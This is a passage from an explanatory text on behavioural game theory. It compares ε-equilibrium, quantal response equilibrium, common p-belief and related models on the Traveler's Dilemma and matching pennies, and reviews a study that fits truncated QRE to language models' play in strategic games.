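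Which claims form an ε-equilibrium depends heavily on the penalty R. When both travellers claim 100 and R = 2, the best deviation is to 99, which gains 1, so (100, 100) is an ε-equilibrium at ε = 1. With R = 50, the same deviation earns 149, a gain of 49. The gain from undercutting is R − 1 at every matching claim above 2. Every matching pair is therefore an ε-equilibrium when ε is at least R − 1, and (2, 2) is the only one when ε is smaller.

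QRE distinguishes between these claims. Suppose a traveller considers raising her claim from c to c + 1. The change in her expected payoff is

Pr(other claims more than c) − R × Pr(other claims c or c + 1)

She gains 1 by raising her claim if the other traveller claims more, but she loses the reward or incurs the penalty if the other's claim equals either of the two she is choosing between. A larger R makes raising the claim less attractive at every point, so a quantal responder shifts towards lower claims. The other traveller does too, which lowers the first traveller's claims further. The table shows the results at λ = 0.1, where an action that pays 10 more is 2.7 times as likely.

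| Penalty R | Rationalizable claim | Gain from undercutting a match | Best response to a uniformly random claim | Average claim in logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 96 or 97 | about 85 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 80 or 81 | about 73 |
| 50 | 2 | 49 | 2 | about 14 |

At R = 50, each traveller claims 2 with a probability of about 55 per cent. At R = 2, each traveller in the logit equilibrium loses about 5 relative to a best response, far below the limit of ln(99)/0.1, or 46. This loss is still larger than the loss of 1 at (100, 100), so a smaller ε doesn't mean an outcome is more likely under QRE.

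In a 1999 paper, Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt tested the traveler's dilemma with human subjects. Subjects could claim between 80 and 200 cents, and the penalty ranged from 5 to 80 cents across treatments. The Nash equilibrium was a claim of 80 cents in every treatment. Average claims ended up close to 200 cents with the smallest penalties and close to 80 with the largest. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025), a guide to running the experiment in class, also reports that decisions may depart sharply from the Nash prediction at low penalties and converge to it at high ones.

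This result contradicts rationalizability at low penalties, but it is consistent with ε-equilibrium. An ε of 15 cents, for instance, allows high matching claims when the penalty is 5 or 10 and rules them out when it is 50 or 80. However, ε-equilibrium doesn't explain why claims at low penalties gathered near 200, since it would equally have allowed everyone to claim 120. QRE predicts both the high claims and their decline.

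A further experiment varied each player's own penalty separately from the other player's. According to *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, the change in a player's own penalty accounted for the whole effect of changing both. Raising only the other player's penalty also lowered claims when the player's own was low. The logit model allows for both effects, since the traveller's own penalty is the R in the formula above and the other's penalty matters only through the claims she expects. But the model alone doesn't imply that changing the other's penalty should add nothing to the effect of changing her own.

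### Is ε arbitrary?

Critics call ε arbitrary because nothing in the theory determines how large a loss players will ignore. In the Traveler's Dilemma, whether (100, 100) counts as an equilibrium depends entirely on the choice of ε. That choice also depends on how one measures payoffs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same deviation gains 1 in total or 0.01 per round, and the gain looks negligible only when measured per round.

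The complaint about units applies equally to λ, which changes whenever the unit of payoff does. The arbitrariness of ε is a more serious problem, but only when ε is part of a prediction. A researcher who reports an agent's exploitability measures or bounds a property of the agent's strategy rather than choosing ε, and needs no assumption about why the agent errs or how often each error should occur. A fitted λ, by contrast, describes an agent well only if its errors roughly follow the logit pattern.

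In two-player zero-sum games, ε measures robustness to an adversary, for the reason given above, which makes exploitability a natural yardstick for poker programs. Defenders of ε make this claim more generally, but it is false in the Traveler's Dilemma. If one traveller undercuts by 1 from (100, 100) with R = 2, that traveller gains 1 and the other loses 3. If one traveller claims 2 instead, the other gets nothing. The small ε measures how little each traveller can gain by deviating, and doesn't limit how much a deviation can hurt the other.

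### Common p-belief

Epsilon-equilibrium relaxes the requirement that players maximize exactly, but one can also relax the requirement that the facts of the game be common knowledge. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, replace certainty with a threshold p. An event is common p-belief if all the players give it a probability of p or more, all of them are at least that confident that the others do too, and so on through every further level.

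*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives an equivalent test that doesn't require checking infinitely many levels of belief. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has occurred that makes everyone believe the fact with probability at least p. An example of such an event is a public announcement that each listener thinks the others probably heard.

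The definition is stricter than it looks, because Ann may be 60 per cent sure of a fact, and 60 per cent sure that Bob is too, without being 60 per cent sure that both are true. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, studies a weaker condition that requires only chains of belief such as "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes". He constructs a case where a fact almost always satisfies this weaker condition at p = 0.999 but is never common belief even at p = 0.501. His construction has about 5 × 10^13213 possible states of the world, though he proves only that at least 9 are necessary.

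Better information can also destroy common p-belief. In another of Morris's examples, nature draws a whole number from 0 up, with 0 very unlikely. If neither player learns anything about the draw, it is common p-belief that the number isn't 0. Suppose instead that one player learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, ... contains the number, and the other learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, ... contains it. If the number is 50, both players are certain that it isn't 0. But the first player thinks it may be 49, at 49 the second would think it may be 48, at 48 the first would think it may be 47, and so on down to 0. For any p of at least one half, it is no longer common p-belief that the number isn't 0, whatever number is drawn.

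#### From common p-belief to approximate equilibrium

Monderer and Samet used common p-belief to work out when an equilibrium survives small doubts about which game the players are in. The reasoning below follows the proof in Oyama's *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (2015). Take a game g with finitely many players and actions, and any Nash equilibrium of g. The actual payoffs may differ from those of g, and each player has private information about them. Assume players know their own payoffs, and let D be the most that any player could gain in g by changing action.

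1. Let players follow the equilibrium of g whenever their own payoffs are those of g and they believe, with probability at least p, that it is common p-belief that everyone's are.
2. Such a player gives probability at least p to the others' following it too, because the event in question is p-evident.
3. If the others do follow it, she can't gain by deviating. If they don't, she gains at most D. Her expected gain is therefore at most (1 − p)D.
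4. The remaining players, who lack this belief, can play best responses to everyone's strategies, and a fixed-point argument shows that such strategies exist.

The result is an ε-equilibrium with ε = (1 − p)D. If the common p-belief holds with high probability, the players nearly always follow the original equilibrium. The outcome is an exact equilibrium if the original one is strict, so that any player who deviates alone loses some positive amount d, and if pd ≥ (1 − p)D. Neither result requires the players to have the same prior beliefs.

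#### Doubts that spread

If each player is nearly certain about the game but common p-belief fails, even approximate equilibria can disappear. Monderer and Samet (1996) give an example in *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*. Nature draws an integer, and numbers far from zero are very unlikely. Each player chooses Even, Odd or Cooperate. A correct guess about the number's parity yields a payoff of 6, and a wrong one yields 0. Cooperate yields 4 if both players choose it and 0 if only one does.

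Each player learns only that the number is one of two neighbours, and the two players' pairs overlap. A guess at the parity then pays about 3 on average, so always cooperating is an equilibrium. If player 1 instead learns the exact number for a single pair very far from zero, she guesses the parity at that pair and gets 6. When player 2's pair overlaps with hers, he thinks there is about a one-in-two chance that she is guessing. Cooperating would pay him only about 2, so he guesses too. Player 1 then has the same reason to guess at the next pair along, and the guessing spreads through all the integers, so the game's only equilibrium has no cooperation.

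Tolerating small losses doesn't restore cooperation if the tolerance applies to each decision. Monderer and Samet report that if players always come within ε of the best they can do given their information, for any ε below 0.1, the probability of cooperation never exceeds 4 per cent, however improbable the affected pair is. If ε instead limits only a player's average loss over all the numbers that nature might draw, player 1 can cooperate at the distant pair too, because her large loss there hardly affects the average. Exploitability is also such an average, so an agent with low exploitability may still play badly in situations that rarely arise.

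#### Doubts about rationality

Players can also have common p-belief that they are rational. In the three-by-three game of the first section, Ann avoids z as long as she gives Bob's r a probability below 4/11, and the later deletions require only that she and Bob each think it more likely than not that the other is following the argument. Their doubts don't accumulate from one round of deletion to the next, so (x, l) is still the only outcome if both players are rational and this is common p-belief for some p above 7/11, or about 64 per cent.

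The Traveler's Dilemma with R = 2 is far more fragile. Suppose a traveller expects the other to claim 2, as the theory predicts, but allows a small probability that the other is irrational and claims 100. Claiming 2 earns her 2 if the other claims 2 and 4 if the other claims 100. Claiming 99 earns her 0 and 101 in the same two cases, so it is better when the probability of a claim of 100 exceeds 2/99, or about 2 per cent. Rationality can therefore be common 0.97-belief while a perfectly rational traveller claims 99. With R = 50 the probability would have to exceed 34 per cent, since claiming 99 against 2 now earns −48. Small doubts about the other player's rationality thus favour high claims when the penalty is low, much as the travellers' own errors do in QRE.

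## What quantal response equilibrium assumes players know

Quantal responders make mistakes, so QRE may seem to do without common knowledge of rationality. But they still have to predict one another, and McKelvey and Palfrey's players assume that the others are quantal responders too. A player who works out her part of a QRE by reasoning alone relies on four premises:

1. Players make mistakes, and costlier mistakes are rarer.
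2. Each player knows how the others' errors are distributed, which in the logit model means knowing their λ.
3. Each player knows the others' payoffs.
4. Each player's beliefs about how often the others choose each action are correct.

### Which premises are weaker

The premise about mistakes is the only one weaker than the standard assumption, and only if λ can take any value. Fixing λ at 1 rules out both players who never err and players who choose at random.

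A QRE assumes that each player knows exactly how error-prone the others are. This is at least as demanding as common knowledge of rationality, under which each player knows that the others make no errors. In asymmetric matching pennies with k = 8, a Row player whose λ is 1 plays Top 95 per cent of the time if Row thinks Column picks at random, and 50 per cent if Row thinks Column is a perfect best responder who predicts Row correctly. Row plays Top at the QRE rate of 84 per cent only if Row knows that Column's λ is also 1. Column's play depends in turn on what Column believes about Row's λ, so Row has to know that as well, and so on for each higher level of belief.

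Players also need to know the shape of the shock distribution. The usual logit shocks imply that the odds between two actions depend only on those two actions' payoffs. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) warns that predictions can be sensitive to a wrong choice of distribution. It proposes an equilibrium concept that gives each player a set of plausible distributions instead of one.

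Rationalizability requires players to know one another's payoffs, but QRE also requires them to know the scale of those payoffs. Doubling all of Column's payoffs leaves every best response unchanged but has the same effect on the equilibrium as doubling Column's λ. If both players start with λ = 1, this doubling lowers the probability that Row plays Top from 84 to 75 per cent and the probability that Column plays Left from 33 to 27 per cent.

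Unlike rationalizability, QRE and Nash equilibrium both require players to have correct beliefs. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, argue that this requirement is more demanding in QRE than in Nash equilibrium. In their example, each player has an action that is better whatever the other does.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **D** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

A best-responding Row plays D whatever she expects Column to do, so a wrong belief does no harm. A logit Row with λ = 1 plays U 12 per cent of the time if she expects Column to play L half the time, and 27 per cent if she is sure Column will play R. In the logit equilibrium, Row plays U 24 per cent of the time and Column plays L 7 per cent, which requires each player to expect exactly the other's probability. Even a perfectly rational player could find these probabilities only by numerical approximation. Goeree and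 Louis think it inconsistent to expect such accurate beliefs of players who make mistakes.

The objection has less force if the equilibrium only needs to hold approximately. If Row's estimate of L is off by 5 percentage points, her own probability of U moves by less than 2 points. Goeree and Louis's experimental results are harder to answer. They ran five versions of asymmetric matching pennies, and Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k each predict the same play in all five. Subjects' choices and beliefs both differed significantly between versions, and the beliefs did not match the choices in any of them.

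### Rational players with private shocks

When the shocks are private parts of the players' payoffs rather than errors, every player best-responds, and the question is what common belief in rationality implies about how often each action appears. (Common belief, unlike common knowledge, can be false. When it is true, Apt proved, it leaves the same actions standing.)

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, developed a general method for such questions. It adds commonly known restrictions on players' beliefs to the usual deletion procedure, without a full model of what everyone might believe about everyone else's beliefs. Epistemic game theorists have since applied this approach to QRE. Suppose the players commonly believe that the shocks follow particular distributions. The procedure then deletes combinations of a shock and an action:

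1. Start with every combination of shocks a player might have and actions she might take.
2. Keep a combination if the action is a best response, for a player with those shocks, to some belief about the opponent. The belief must give the opponent's shocks their known distribution and must give no weight to combinations already deleted.
3. Repeat for both players until nothing more goes.

A set of choice frequencies is Δᵖ-rationalizable, where p stands for the known shock distributions, if players whose shocks follow those distributions can produce it using only the surviving combinations. Every QRE that comes from such shocks is Δᵖ-rationalizable, because each player best-responds, given her shocks, to a correct belief about the others. The combinations that occur in the QRE therefore justify one another, and no round deletes them.

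The converse can fail, for example in asymmetric matching pennies with k = 8. If Row believes that Column plays Left with probability q, the logit rule gives the share of Row players whose shocks make them prefer Top. Before any deletion, q could be anything from 0 to 1, so at λ = 1 this share lies between 27 and almost 100 per cent. Column can use that range to narrow the range of probabilities for Left, which narrows the range for Top, and so on.

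| Round | Top, λ = 1 | Left, λ = 1 | Top, λ = 3 | Left, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27–100% | 27–73% | 5–100% | 5–95% |
| 2 | 76–99% | 27–61% | 13–100% | 5–94% |
| 3 | 76–98% | 27–37% | 13–100% | 5–90% |
| 5 | 77–88% | 32–37% | 13–100% | 5–90% |
| Limit | 84% | 33% | 13–100% | 5–90% |
| Logit equilibrium | 84% | 33% | 76% | 17% |

At λ = 1 the ranges converge to the logit equilibrium, so correct beliefs follow from the other assumptions. At λ = 3, where the shocks are smaller and players are closer to exact payoff maximizers, the ranges stop shrinking after three rounds, and correct beliefs must be assumed separately. Players with small shocks react strongly to what they expect, so different beliefs about the opponent lead to very different play, and common belief in rationality can't rule those beliefs out.

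In Ann and Bob's coordination game, where each player's action makes the matching one more attractive to the other, the surviving range for each action runs exactly from its lowest to its highest QRE probability. Up to λ = 2, the only QRE is uniform play, so that is also the only Δᵖ-rationalizable outcome. At λ = 3, Ann can play u anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent of the time. Bob can do the same with l, and the two can lean towards different outcomes. In games with more players or more actions, the procedure generally leaves more outcomes than the equilibria alone.

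#### When players know only a general property

Players might instead commonly believe only that the shock distributions are monotone, so that an action with a higher expected payoff is chosen more often. This weaker restriction gives Δᴹ-rationalizability, which includes all the choice frequencies in a rank-dependent choice equilibrium. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, proposed this set-valued generalization of QRE to avoid choosing a functional form.

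The three-by-three game of the first section shows what monotonicity alone can establish. For simplicity, we assume that everyone in the same role holds the same belief. Bob's r never has a higher payoff than l or c, so it is his least frequent action, played at most one third of the time. Ann's z therefore never has a higher expected payoff than x or y, so it is her least frequent action. This gives Bob's l a higher expected payoff than c, so he plays l more often. These steps follow the order of the original deletion, but they rank actions instead of removing them. They can't reproduce the last step, because x has a higher expected payoff than y only if Bob plays l sufficiently more often than c, and the ranking doesn't determine how much more often he plays it.

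In asymmetric matching pennies, monotonicity alone does not rule out any pattern of play. Row may play Top less than half the time if Row expects Column to play Left less than one time in eight. Column may play Left that rarely if Column expects Row to play Top more than half the time. Each expectation can be justified by another in this way, indefinitely and without contradiction. The own-payoff effect, which holds in every regular QRE, therefore depends on correct beliefs as well as on graded responses.

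### Hidden shocks or mistakes

If Row plays Top 84 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 33 per cent, two explanations fit equally well. The players may be rational and have private reasons that the payoff table omits, or they may care only about the payoffs in the table and sometimes make mistakes. Goeree and colleagues note that economists more often attribute the noise to unobserved variables than to bounded rationality. Some regular response rules can't be produced by adding random shocks to the payoffs, so the first explanation doesn't apply to them.

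Whether Row's play is a mistake depends on how the shocks are interpreted. If they are errors, Row loses 0.26 per play by not always choosing Top, and a tool that calculated expected payoffs would help. If they are real payoffs, Row plays Bottom only when Bottom is worth more at that moment. Row is then better off by 0.17 per play, counting the shocks, than if it always chose Top, and forcing it to follow the tool would do harm.

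Further evidence can sometimes distinguish errors from private reasons. Someone who has misjudged the payoffs may change her choice when shown the calculation, while someone with a private reason should stick with hers. If the private reason is a lasting taste, each person will choose the same way every time and only the population will look random. A private reason that changes from one play to the next is much harder to tell from an error.

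Whether QRE requires common knowledge of rationality therefore depends on whether noisy choices are explained by hidden shocks or by mistakes. The hidden-shock account keeps the assumption in full and adds common knowledge of the shock distribution. The mistake account drops rationality, but players who reason their way to the equilibrium need common knowledge of the error distribution instead.

### Two copies of a model, and a model facing a person

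Two copies of one language model may not meet these conditions even if they have the same λ, because they may not know its value. If the copies have the same weights and sampling settings and receive equivalent prompts, their choice probabilities are the same, so any λ that describes one describes the other. But a copy doesn't normally have access to the probabilities behind its own answers, and it may not know that its opponent is a copy.

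A developer could measure λ and put the number in both prompts, along with the fact that both contain it. Alternatively, the copies could estimate λ from a shared record of play, but this would take a lot of data. In asymmetric matching pennies at λ = 1, estimating Row's λ with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 270 observed choices, even if the frequency of Left is known exactly. The estimate would also have to hold in the game being played, and a change in the prompt's wording might alter λ.

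Putting the same payoff table in both prompts gives each copy the payoffs but doesn't tell it that they govern the other copy's choice. In a symmetric game, copies easily satisfy the requirement that players hold identical beliefs, which Goeree and Louis find unrealistic for people. But those beliefs can be wrong, for example if both copies expect the other to play at random and neither does. Sharing weights also doesn't make large payoff losses rarer. If both copies misread the table in the same way, they may make the same high-loss mistake every time.

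A language model facing a person knows less about its opponent. Its training text may include reports of experiments, from which it could estimate how often people choose Top, but this person's λ may be far from the average. The person may assume that a computer makes no errors. A Row player with λ = 1 who believed this would play Top half the time instead of 84 per cent of the time. The person also has to guess what the payoffs mean to an opponent that can't spend money. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer drop the assumption that all players have the same λ and, in one version of their model, let players underestimate how responsive others are.

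### Equilibrium without reasoning about others

Defenders of QRE can reply that nobody has to solve the equations. Goeree and colleagues describe an equilibrium as a state with no opportunity for learning, because the players' beliefs already match what happens. A player can reach it by counting how often the opponent takes each action and responding to the count. She doesn't need to know the opponent's λ or payoffs, or to start with correct beliefs.

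In asymmetric matching pennies, players who respond to each other's latest frequencies are carrying out the repeated substitution described in the second section. At λ = 1, if Row starts by playing Top 95 per cent of the time, that frequency drops to 79 per cent once Column has reacted, then rises to 87, and play settles at the equilibrium. At λ = 3, play does not settle this way, but players who respond to averages over a long history adjust more gradually and can still reach the equilibrium. *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games* (Gressani, 2015) builds learning into the equilibrium concept. Some training algorithms for game-playing programs also converge to a QRE.

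This reply answers the objection about knowledge only where players can learn. They must play the same game, or very similar ones, many times, and see what the opponent did or at least what their own actions earned. The opponent's behaviour must also be stable enough for past frequencies to predict future ones. Experiments in which subjects meet a new partner each round can satisfy these conditions if the population as a whole is stable. A single negotiation or a first encounter with an unfamiliar payoff table cannot satisfy them.

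Self-play training provides plenty of repetition and feedback, but the opponent changes with every update, so past frequencies become a reliable guide only if training stabilizes. A language model with fixed weights can learn about its opponent only from the text in its context. If it plays a person 100 times in one conversation, it can count the person's past moves in the transcript. But each round also lengthens the transcript, which may change how the model plays, so the person may be learning about a changing opponent.

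## Models in which error rates are not common knowledge

In a first encounter, players have no record of play from which to learn how error-prone the others are. Several models keep QRE's assumption that players choose better actions more often, but let players be wrong about one another's λ, or about one another's behaviour in general. These models are difficult to apply because a noisy player with correct beliefs can make the same choices as a precise player with wrong ones.

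### One precision for oneself, another for others

Weizsäcker's *Ignoring the rationality of others* (2003) gives each player two parameters, one for the precision of her own choices and one for the precision she attributes to her opponent. Take asymmetric matching pennies with k = 8. Suppose Row has precision λ and thinks that Column has precision μ and predicts Row correctly. If q̂ is the probability that Row gives to Left, then Row's probability of Top, p, solves

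logit(p) = λ(8q̂ − 1)

logit(q̂) = μ(1 − 2p)

These look like the equations for a logit equilibrium, but the second describes only Row's belief about Column. Column has a similar pair of equations, containing Column's belief about Row. If both players have λ = 1 and each thinks the other's is 0.5, Row expects Left 40 per cent of the time and plays Top 90 per cent, while Column expects Top 74 per cent of the time and plays Left 38 per cent. In the logit equilibrium at λ = 1, Row plays Top 84 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 33 per cent. Row plays Top more often than in that equilibrium because Row expects Column to move less far away from Left.

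In three sets of experimental data, Weizsäcker found that people play on average as if they significantly underestimated their opponents' rationality. Their choices alone do not establish that they hold this belief. An analyst who assumed correct beliefs could explain the frequencies of 90 and 38 per cent equally well with a λ of 1.07 for Row and 0.59 for Column. Column would then appear much noisier than Row, although both have a λ of 1.

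### Subjective, heterogeneous and truncated QRE

Rogers and colleagues built a more general framework in which players differ in λ and hold their own beliefs about how λ varies among the others. Let pᵢⱼ(λ) be the probability that player i takes action j when her precision is λ. Player k, whose own precision is λₖ, expects i to take action j with probability

σᵢⱼ = ∫ pᵢⱼ(λ) f(λ | λₖ) dλ

where f is k's belief about i's precision. Player k calculates expected payoffs from these probabilities and responds by the logit rule at λₖ. In a subjective QRE this holds for every player at every λ. The players agree on what someone with a given λ would do, and disagree only about how common each λ is. Weizsäcker's model belongs to this family, with each belief concentrated on a single value.

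In a heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows the true distribution of λ, but not the λ of the person they face. Ordinary QRE is the special case in which the distribution has only one value. A mixed population does not behave like a single player with an intermediate λ. Suppose half the people have λ = 0 and half have λ = 2. When one of two actions pays 1 more, 69 per cent of the population choose it, which matches a single λ of 0.80. When it pays 3 more, 75 per cent choose it, which matches a single λ of only 0.36. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, showed that such populations have a representative player, but except in rare cases that player's noise can't be independent and identically distributed across actions, even if every individual's is.

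In a truncated QRE, each player believes that no one's λ exceeds a limit θ, which rises with the player's own λ. The player is right about the relative frequencies of values up to θ, so if F is the true cumulative distribution, the believed distribution over that range is F(λ)/F(θ). Rogers and colleagues expect such beliefs because people tend to be overconfident about their relative skill and because considering more types of opponent takes more effort. They also argue that someone who could work out what a more precise player would do would generally want to do it herself.

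Cognitive hierarchy is a limiting case of truncated QRE. Suppose λ takes only the values 0, γ, 2γ and so on, and a player with λ = kγ is at level k. Each player above level 0 believes that everyone else is at a lower level, and she knows the relative proportions of those levels. Level 0 picks at random, level 1 responds with precision γ to random play, and level 2 responds with precision 2γ to a mixture of levels 0 and 1. As γ grows without limit, every level above 0 approaches an exact best response. Rogers and colleagues proved that in almost all finite games the limit is the model that Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, in which the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. If each player instead believes that everyone else is exactly one level below her, the limit is the level-k model.

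### Noisy introspection

Goeree and Holt's noisy introspection model (2004) does not require the players' strategies to form an equilibrium. A player asks what the other will do, what the other thinks she will do, and so on, with more noise at each step. *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017) defines a version in which her own choice has precision λ, her prediction of the other's choice has precision λ/t, the next step has λ/t², and so on, for some t above 1. Distant steps are so noisy that the predicted choices are nearly uniform whatever the player assumes beyond them, so the model always yields a single prediction.

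Three steps are enough for Row in asymmetric matching pennies with k = 8, λ = 1 and t = 2. The calculation starts with the most distant step.

1. If Column chose evenly, Top would pay 3 more than Bottom. At precision 1/4, that makes the probability of Top 68 per cent. This is what Row thinks Column expects of Row.
2. If Column expects that, Left pays Column 0.36 less than Right. At precision 1/2, the probability of Left is 46 per cent. This is what Row expects of Column.
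3. Given that expectation, Top pays Row 2.64 more than Bottom, and at precision 1 Row plays Top 93 per cent of the time.

Further steps change Row's answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. By the same reasoning, Column expects Row to play Top 81 per cent of the time and plays Left 35 per cent of the time. The table compares this model with the others, with each player's own λ equal to 1 throughout.

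| | Row expects Left | Row plays Top | Column expects Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit equilibrium | 33% | 84% | 84% | 33% |
| Each thinks the other's λ is 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 74% | 38% |
| Noisy introspection, t = 2 | 46% | 93% | 81% | 35% |
| Noisy introspection, very large t | 50% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Expectations match behaviour only in the logit equilibrium. In the other three cases, Row plays Top more often than in any logit equilibrium with a common λ, where the maximum is just under 85 per cent. At this λ, noisy introspection approaches the logit equilibrium as t falls towards 1. When t is very large, each player expects the other to play at random, so she is a level-1 player who makes mistakes.

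Precision can also decline in other patterns. If it is infinite for the first k steps of reasoning and zero afterward, the player is a level-k player, who best-responds k times in succession, starting from random play. According to Goeree and Louis, noisy introspection can also be read as a stochastic version of rationalizability. A rationalizable action rests on an endless chain of beliefs in which each action is a best response to the next, whereas in noisy introspection each link is a noisy response.

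### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium has no λ of either kind and instead imposes two conditions. Players choose an action more often if it has a higher expected payoff given their beliefs. The ranking of actions by expected payoff must also be the same under those beliefs as under the other players' actual behaviour. Beliefs may be wrong, and may differ between players, as long as they preserve this ranking. An M equilibrium is the set of all choices and beliefs that meet the two conditions for a given ranking.

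In asymmetric matching pennies with k = 8, the only M equilibrium has Row playing Top between 50 and 100 per cent of the time and Column playing Left between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the time. Regular QRE allows the same frequencies, but in M equilibrium the players' beliefs need not be correct. Row may expect any frequency of Left above 12.5 per cent, and Column may expect any frequency of Top above 50 per cent.

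As the previous section showed, common belief in monotone responses rules out nothing in this game. If players are also right about which action gives the higher payoff, the earlier argument that Row must favour Top holds, even if their other beliefs are wrong.

A researcher can test M equilibrium without estimating a parameter or choosing a functional form, and the predicted set shrinks quickly as the number of players or actions grows. M equilibrium can also reveal coordination problems that other theories miss. For example, some three-by-three games have one Nash equilibrium and one QRE but several M equilibria. When Goeree and Louis ran such games, their subjects' choices and stated beliefs showed difficulty coordinating.

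M equilibrium predicts a set of frequencies and treats all of them equally. A Row player who chooses Top 51 per cent of the time fits as well as one who chooses it 99 per cent of the time, so the theory cannot be used to tell which is noisier. It also does not predict how strongly play responds to the stakes. Raising k from 8 to 80 does not change the range for Top. Goeree and Louis also offer a version that makes point predictions, μ equilibrium, in which the probability of an action depends only on its rank. If everyone takes the better of two actions 80 per cent of the time, Row plays Top 80 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 20 per cent of the time for every k above 5, so this version also leaves out the effect of the stakes.

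### Which model predicts people best

Rogers and colleagues had 74 students play 17 games once each, and two of the games show why no simple model fits best in every game. In the first, a player chooses A, B or C, and C is the best response to C. A player who starts by assuming a random opponent and repeatedly works out the best response never reaches C, because the best response to random play is B, the best response to B is A, and the best response to A is B. Yet 63 per cent of the students chose C. QRE with λ = 1.05 predicts 64 per cent, while the best-fitting cognitive hierarchy model predicts that everyone chooses at random.

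The second game is asymmetric matching pennies with k = 5 and payoffs ten times as large, except that the payoff table lists Bottom twice and Right twice. The students chose Top 78 per cent of the time and Left 71 per cent. Cognitive hierarchy predicts 73 and 50 per cent, but QRE predicts only 51 and 33, partly because the logit rule gives each copy of an action its own share of the probability. The best-fitting λ for this game is 0.12, about a ninth of the value for the first game, although the same students played both.

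Wright and Leyton-Brown ran a much larger comparison, using ten published datasets with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to about nine tenths of the games and scored it on the rest by the probability it gave to the choices people made. A model therefore got no credit for adjusting its parameters to the games on which they tested it. Besides QRE, noisy introspection, level-k and cognitive hierarchy, they tested a model by Stahl and Wilson from 1994 that they call quantal level-k:

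- Level 0 chooses uniformly at random.
- Level 1 makes a logit response to level 0, with precision λ₁.
- Level 2 makes a logit response with precision λ₂ to an imagined level-1 player, whose precision λ₁₍₂₎ need not equal λ₁.

They also tried Nash equilibrium, but in 82 per cent of the games every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody took. They therefore added uniformly random errors, and the fitted error rate was well over one half. QRE and noisy introspection did well on the same datasets as each other, while level-k and cognitive hierarchy did better on others and on the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which combines graded errors with limited depth of reasoning, performed best on the pooled data, and on most of the individual datasets no other model did significantly better.

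Its fitted parameters are hard to take literally. On the pooled data, 32 per cent of people are classified as level 0, 42 per cent as level 1 and 26 per cent as level 2. The median precisions, for payoffs in cents, are 0.16 for level 1 and 0.56 for level 2, but level-2 players respond as if level 1's precision were only 0.05. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the more sophisticated people greatly underestimate the less sophisticated ones, much as Weizsäcker's subjects seemed to do.

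Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected another explanation. A level-2 player who knows that many people choose at random will also expect noisy play, and quantal level-k can express this only by lowering λ₁₍₂₎. They tested models in which each level responds to the actual mixture of lower levels, as in cognitive hierarchy, and knows their true precision. The simplest has two parameters, the average level and a single λ for everyone. It gave the held-out choices a likelihood about 65 times as high as five-parameter quantal level-k did. The extra parameter had apparently captured people's awareness of random players rather than a mistake about level 1. Weizsäcker's finding is open to the same doubt, because believing that some opponents choose at random can lead to the same play as believing that all are imprecise.

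### Truncated QRE fitted to language models

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied truncated QRE to 22 language models from 2024 and early 2025. The 13 games included zero-sum games, coordination games such as the Stag Hunt, variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game played in turns, and games in which a player is unsure of the opponent's type. Each model played each game 30 times in separate runs at a sampling temperature of 1.

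For every model and game, they estimated τ and γ by maximum likelihood. They interpret τ, the average level, as depth of reasoning and γ as an adjustment for the game's context. A level-k player has precision kγ. As printed, their formula multiplies the lower levels' probabilities together, whereas Rogers and colleagues average them, weighting each level by how common it is.

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest τ, alone or jointly, in seven games, DeepSeek-R1 in five and OpenAI's o1 in four. DeepSeek-R1's τ was 4.226 in one coordination game and 0.075 in the basic zero-sum game, while o1's was 4.741 in that zero-sum game and 0.143 in the basic Prisoner's Dilemma type of game. Prompting a model to reason step by step had no consistent effect, raising Claude 3 Opus's τ from 1.131 to 4.264 in the basic zero-sum game and lowering GPT-4o's from 1.543 to 0.511.

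Jia and colleagues also told the models to adopt personas with different demographic features and regressed τ on those features. GPT-4o's τ was 0.27 higher with a female persona than with a male one, about twice the standard error. They report that Gemma 2 reasons more deeply with a heterosexual persona than with a sexual-minority one, but each of the three differences is smaller than two standard errors. With 22 coefficients for each of 22 models, about 24 would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The result for female personas is more credible than most, since Claude 3 Opus and one of IBM's small Granite models show significant effects in the same direction.

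#### Does τ measure depth?

In many of these games, τ is probably not a measure of depth. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting always pays exactly 1 more. If a model defects in 24 of 30 runs, truncated QRE can reproduce that frequency with an average level of 0.9 if γ is very large, 1.8 if γ = 1, or 3.2 if γ = 0.5. Truncated QRE has two free parameters and the data contain only one frequency, so greater depth can offset lower precision without any loss of fit.

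Even if γ is fixed, the game can't reveal how many steps a player took. Every level above 0 prefers to defect, so a level-1 player and a level-5 player with high precision do the same thing. When γ is very large, only level 0 ever cooperates, and it does so half the time. Level 0 makes up a share e^(−τ) of a Poisson distribution, which gives

τ = −ln(2 × share of cooperative choices)

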